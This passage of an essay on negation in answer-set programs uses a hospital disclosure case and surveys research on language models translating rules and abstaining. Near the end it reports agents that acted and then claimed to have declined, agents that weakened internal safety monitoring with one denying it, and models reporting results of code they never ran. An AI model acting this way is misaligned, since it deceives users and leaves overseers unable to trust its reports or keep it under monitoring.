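With the original rule, there are now two belief sets for Carl, one containing `estranged(carl)` and no verdict, and the other containing `-estranged(carl)` and `permitted(tell(carl))`. Because the permission does not hold in both sets, `ask(carl)` holds in both. If either fact about estrangement is already recorded, it satisfies the new line and there is only one belief set for Carl.

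The effect of the either-or line depends on how the permission rule tests for estrangement:

| Condition in the rule | Without the either-or line | With it |
|---|---|---|
| `not estranged(R)` | permitted, no question | permitted in one belief set, question in both |
| `not K estranged(R)` | permitted, no question | permitted in both, no question |
| `not M estranged(R)` | permitted, no question | permitted in neither, question in both |
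| `-estranged(R)` | not permitted, question | permitted in one belief set, question in both |

The condition in the second row, `not K estranged(R)`, is easy to misuse. Like the presumption of innocence, it treats Carl as not estranged unless he is known to be, so the rule permits telling him even in the belief set where he is estranged. A programmer who adds both K and the either-or line has represented the hospital's ignorance correctly but written a rule that doesn't take it into account.

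### The price in questions

Suppose 200 next of kin call in a day. The records list 4 as estranged from the patient and 10 as on good terms, and contain nothing about the other 186, 6 of whom are in fact estranged.

| Program | Questions to staff | Estranged relatives told without a question |
|---|---|---|
| `not estranged(R)` alone | 4 | 6 |
| `-estranged(R)`, or `not estranged(R)` with the either-or line | 190 | 0 |
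| the same, with a question at admission | 45 | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 186 questions and prevents 6 disclosures, or 31 extra questions per disclosure prevented. The either-or line leads to no fewer questions than requiring `-estranged(R)`, because both make the assistant ask whenever the record is blank.

The either-or line does save questions when the unknown fact makes no difference to the verdict. Suppose one rule permits telling the result to next of kin who are not estranged, and another permits telling it to estranged next of kin who hold a power of attorney. Carl is next of kin and holds a power of attorney, so he may have the result whether or not he is estranged. Neither rule applies while the program lacks a line saying that he is either estranged or not, so the assistant asks. Once that line is added, every belief set contains the permission and the assistant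 doesn't need to ask.

Real rules have more than one exception, and each can leave the assistant with another open question. If a permission has five exceptions, and the records settle each of them independently for 90 per cent of callers, they settle all five for only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the assistant has at least one question about each of the others. The best defence of default negation in conditions is that a rule requiring proof against every exception often fails to apply. The programmer has to decide for each exception whether a blank record is good enough evidence that it does not hold.

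The third row of the table comes from making the blank informative. Staff ask patients on admission whether they are estranged from their next of kin, and the program treats silence as a no only where somebody asked:

```
-estranged(R) :- next_of_kin(R), asked_at_admission(R), not estranged(R).
estranged(R) or -estranged(R) :- next_of_kin(R), not asked_at_admission(R).
```

If staff reach 150 of the 186 patients and 5 of those report an estrangement, the assistant produces questions about those 5, the 4 already on file and the 36 nobody asked. The second rule also contains a `not`, but that one is harmless because a forgotten entry leads to a question.

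A hospital that cannot afford the questions can at least mark the permissions that depend on a blank:

```
by_silence(R) :- next_of_kin(R), not estranged(R), not -estranged(R).
```

Carl would still get the result, but an auditor could count such cases and check a sample.

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, apply the either-or method to school admissions in Madrid. When the user leaves out a fact, their system considers both the case where it is true and the case where it is false. For one applicant, student 4, it is unknown whether the student receives a minimum-income benefit or holds an English certificate. When the user queries whether the student gets a place, the system assumes the student has both and finds a model in which the answer is yes. The opposite query also succeeds when the system assumes the student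 receives no benefit. The table of results lists a "yes", with a note that other assumptions would change it. A clerk who ran only the first query could admit the student on two unverified assumptions. Arias and colleagues point out that comparing the models would show which missing fact decides the case.

The system considers both the true and false cases only for facts that somebody has selected, seven in the published example. A disability in the family would meet the same requirement as the benefit, but disability is not among the seven. In the explanation of why student 4 might be refused, the absence of the benefit is therefore an assumption, while the entry for disability says only that there is no evidence of one. Arias and colleagues kept the list short for brevity. A hospital would have to draw up its own, and if it left an exception off, the program would still give definite permission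 when nobody knew whether that exception applied.

### A feature with no predicate

Now suppose a nurse has correctly recorded `-estranged(carl)`, and the test shows that the patient has a heritable heart condition. Telling Carl the result would also tell him about his own risk, and he may have decided long ago that he would rather not know. The policy's author was thinking about the patient's privacy, so the program has no predicate for what a result reveals about the person who hears it. Its single answer set permits the disclosure, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask whether Carl wants to know.

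Negation can't fix this, because both `not` and `-` have to be applied to an atom. K and M compare belief sets built from the program's own atoms, and an either-or line has to name its alternatives. A programmer can write a rule that reports the gap about estrangement, as `by_silence` does, but not one for the heritable risk, because the program has no atom for it. A report that no case is unsettled therefore means only that the program found no gap among the features its author thought of.

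A programmer could add a catch-all predicate, `other_reason(R)`, for anything the rules leave out. If the condition is `not other_reason(R)`, the assistant goes ahead unless somebody has already objected. If it is `-other_reason(R)`, a person has to certify in every case that no other reason exists. The `not` version is weaker but still worth having, because it lets a nurse stop the disclosure without waiting for a new rule, provided the nurse notices the problem.

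Tests of moral reasoning often leave out this kind of noticing. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most test cases are "pre-highlighted", meaning that their writers have already removed the irrelevant details and described the rest in words such as "steal" or "lie". They gave six language models 12 such cases from published work, and hundreds of lay assessors compared the models' answers with those of other lay people. Four of the models were better than the lay people at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was worse. On 12 new cases, with the loaded words removed and irrelevant details mixed in, three models were worse than the lay people and none was better. The published estimates imply that assessors would prefer the weakest model's answer to a lay person's about 41 per cent of the time.

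The models date from early 2025, and the researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each case, so the result is weak evidence of how current models compare with an average person. The change between the two experiments is more informative. A logic program receives every case with the relevant facts already marked, because its predicates determine in advance what can count.

### Where negative facts come from

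Requiring `-estranged(R)` works only if something supplies the negative fact, and ordinary sources rarely do. A hospital database has a field for the next of kin but probably none for whether the patient is on good terms with them. Nurses record quarrels more often than they record that there were none. An object detector lists what it has found, so its list omits an object hidden behind a van just as it omits one that isn't there.

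A program can sometimes infer a negative fact from a positive one. If Carl has sat at the patient's bedside every day this week, a rule might let the program conclude that he is not estranged. When no such rule applies, someone has to check, and the record should show what they checked and when. The patient's answer from an admission six years ago does not establish whether Carl is estranged today.

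Software that reads documents may not notice what is missing from them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed items and false alarms. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of the insertions. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores on the original task by an average of 35.7 per cent.

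These models are also from early 2025, and any file-comparison tool does the task perfectly. The marker's effect is still useful to a hospital, because an entry that reads "relationship with next of kin: not asked" gives a model or a clerk something to find.

### Language models as translators

A hospital that wanted its admission notes in the program would probably have a language model turn them into facts and rules. Models have become good at writing answer-set programs. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems and the best accuracy on a set of 200 translation problems was 58.5 per cent. Szeider built a new set of 128 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all of them in every run when it could test its programs on a solver and correct them.

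Problems of this kind state everything the solver needs, and Szeider's instructions to the model include the closed-world assumption. One puzzle concerns knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The program for it contains this rule:

```
knave(X) :- person(X), not knight(X).
```

The rule is correct for the puzzle, because everyone in it is one or the other and the program tries both. A model that used the same kind of rule in the hospital case would write `-estranged(X) :- next_of_kin(X), not estranged(X)`, and Carl would get the same result again. Other translation work has similar limits. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) also targets logic puzzles, and *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) restricts its programs to rule types without strong negation.

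Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether language models can follow a stated reading of "not". They generated 120 programs, translated them into English, and used solvers to find the right answer under four readings: Prolog's, the well-founded semantics, truth in some stable model and truth in every stable model. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. Three smaller open models scored between 31 and 74 per cent, depending on the model and the reading, and changed their answers more than half the time when the same rules came in a different order. On a separate set of 44 programs, under the well-founded semantics, the smaller models scored 49 to 62 per cent when they did the reasoning and 74 to 95 per cent when they only translated the problem for a solver. *PrologMCP* (2026) likewise traces most of the remaining errors in nearly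 all the systems it tested to negation. The models tended to use Prolog's reading although the task specified another.

When nobody specified a reading and rules depended on each other in a loop through "not", the two leading models asserted a conclusion only if every consistent way of resolving the loop supported it. That caution would suit the colonel's two competing defaults, but it does not help with Carl, because the next-of-kin rule contains no loop. Without a loop, all four readings give the same result, which here is that telling him is permitted. A model with a perfect score would therefore make the same mistake as the solver. Bao and colleagues left strong negation for future work, so their test does not show whether a model can distinguish an unrecorded estrangement from one that somebody has denied.

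Models can also add facts that are not in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which studies the translation of legal text into solver code, found invented premises, such as obligations the source never stated. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists invented premises and dropped conditions among the errors to look for, along with the older problem of misplaced negation. In the hospital's case, dropping a condition would turn "the next of kin, unless estranged" into "the next of kin".

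An invented `-estranged(carl)` is worse than a missing one because it satisfies the strict rule, prevents the either-or line from splitting, and removes Carl from the list that `by_silence` produces. The solver treats it the same as a fact that a nurse checked, so strong negation is only as trustworthy as the source of the negative literals. The hospital could require a cited line from the notes for each one and have a script or a person check that the line supports it. The hospital should also run the solver itself rather than rely on a model's report of the output, since *Know Your Limits* found models reporting results from code they had not executed.

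### When a model should leave the value blank

The translator's form could offer three values for estrangement: yes, no and not stated. This helps only if the model selects "not stated" when it should. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested a similar choice by removing the correct answer from clinical questions and including "insufficient information" among the options. Even the better models selected it in fewer than 40 per cent of cases.

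*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study, put more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets to 20 models. Scores for declining to answer ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing, to near-perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carl's case resembles those in MediQ, since an answer exists but the record lacks it. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate at which two models correctly declined by an average of 24 per cent. These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

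Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured that last step separately. The models they tested declined to answer only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions that lacked a necessary premise. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, one model detected the gap in 77.8 per cent of cases but declined in only 63.6 per cent. The researchers then trained models to state first whether a question was answerable and to stop if it was not. Those models declined nearly every time they detected a gap. The hospital's program needed the same connection between detecting a gap and stopping. In Dina's case, it could derive a question and a permission together until disclosure depended on a known permission.

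Ambiguity seems harder to notice than absence. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six image-interpreting models on 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3 per cent of the time when the object was not in the picture, but 2.6 per cent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. The hospital's first `ask` rule had the same weakness. It caught Carl's empty record but missed Dina's illegible one.

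A high rate of declining doesn't by itself show good judgment, because a model that always declined would score perfectly on a test of declining alone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs matches a task the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification, and the agent gets credit only for handling both correctly. Of 17 models available by May 2026, the best succeeded on 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models carried out 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have and held back on 59.1 per cent of the others. They did better when a tool was missing or broken (61 per cent of pairs) than when information was missing or conflicting (40 per cent). They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In 2.6 per cent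 of the cases that called for restraint, the agent acted first and then told the user it had declined. OpenAI disclosed a similar denial in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them then denied it.

This design is close to the test the ethical planners lacked, and it would also suit the hospital's program. One record in each pair would state that Carl is not estranged, and the other would leave the entry blank. The original next-of-kin rule would fail every pair because it permits the disclosure in both cases.
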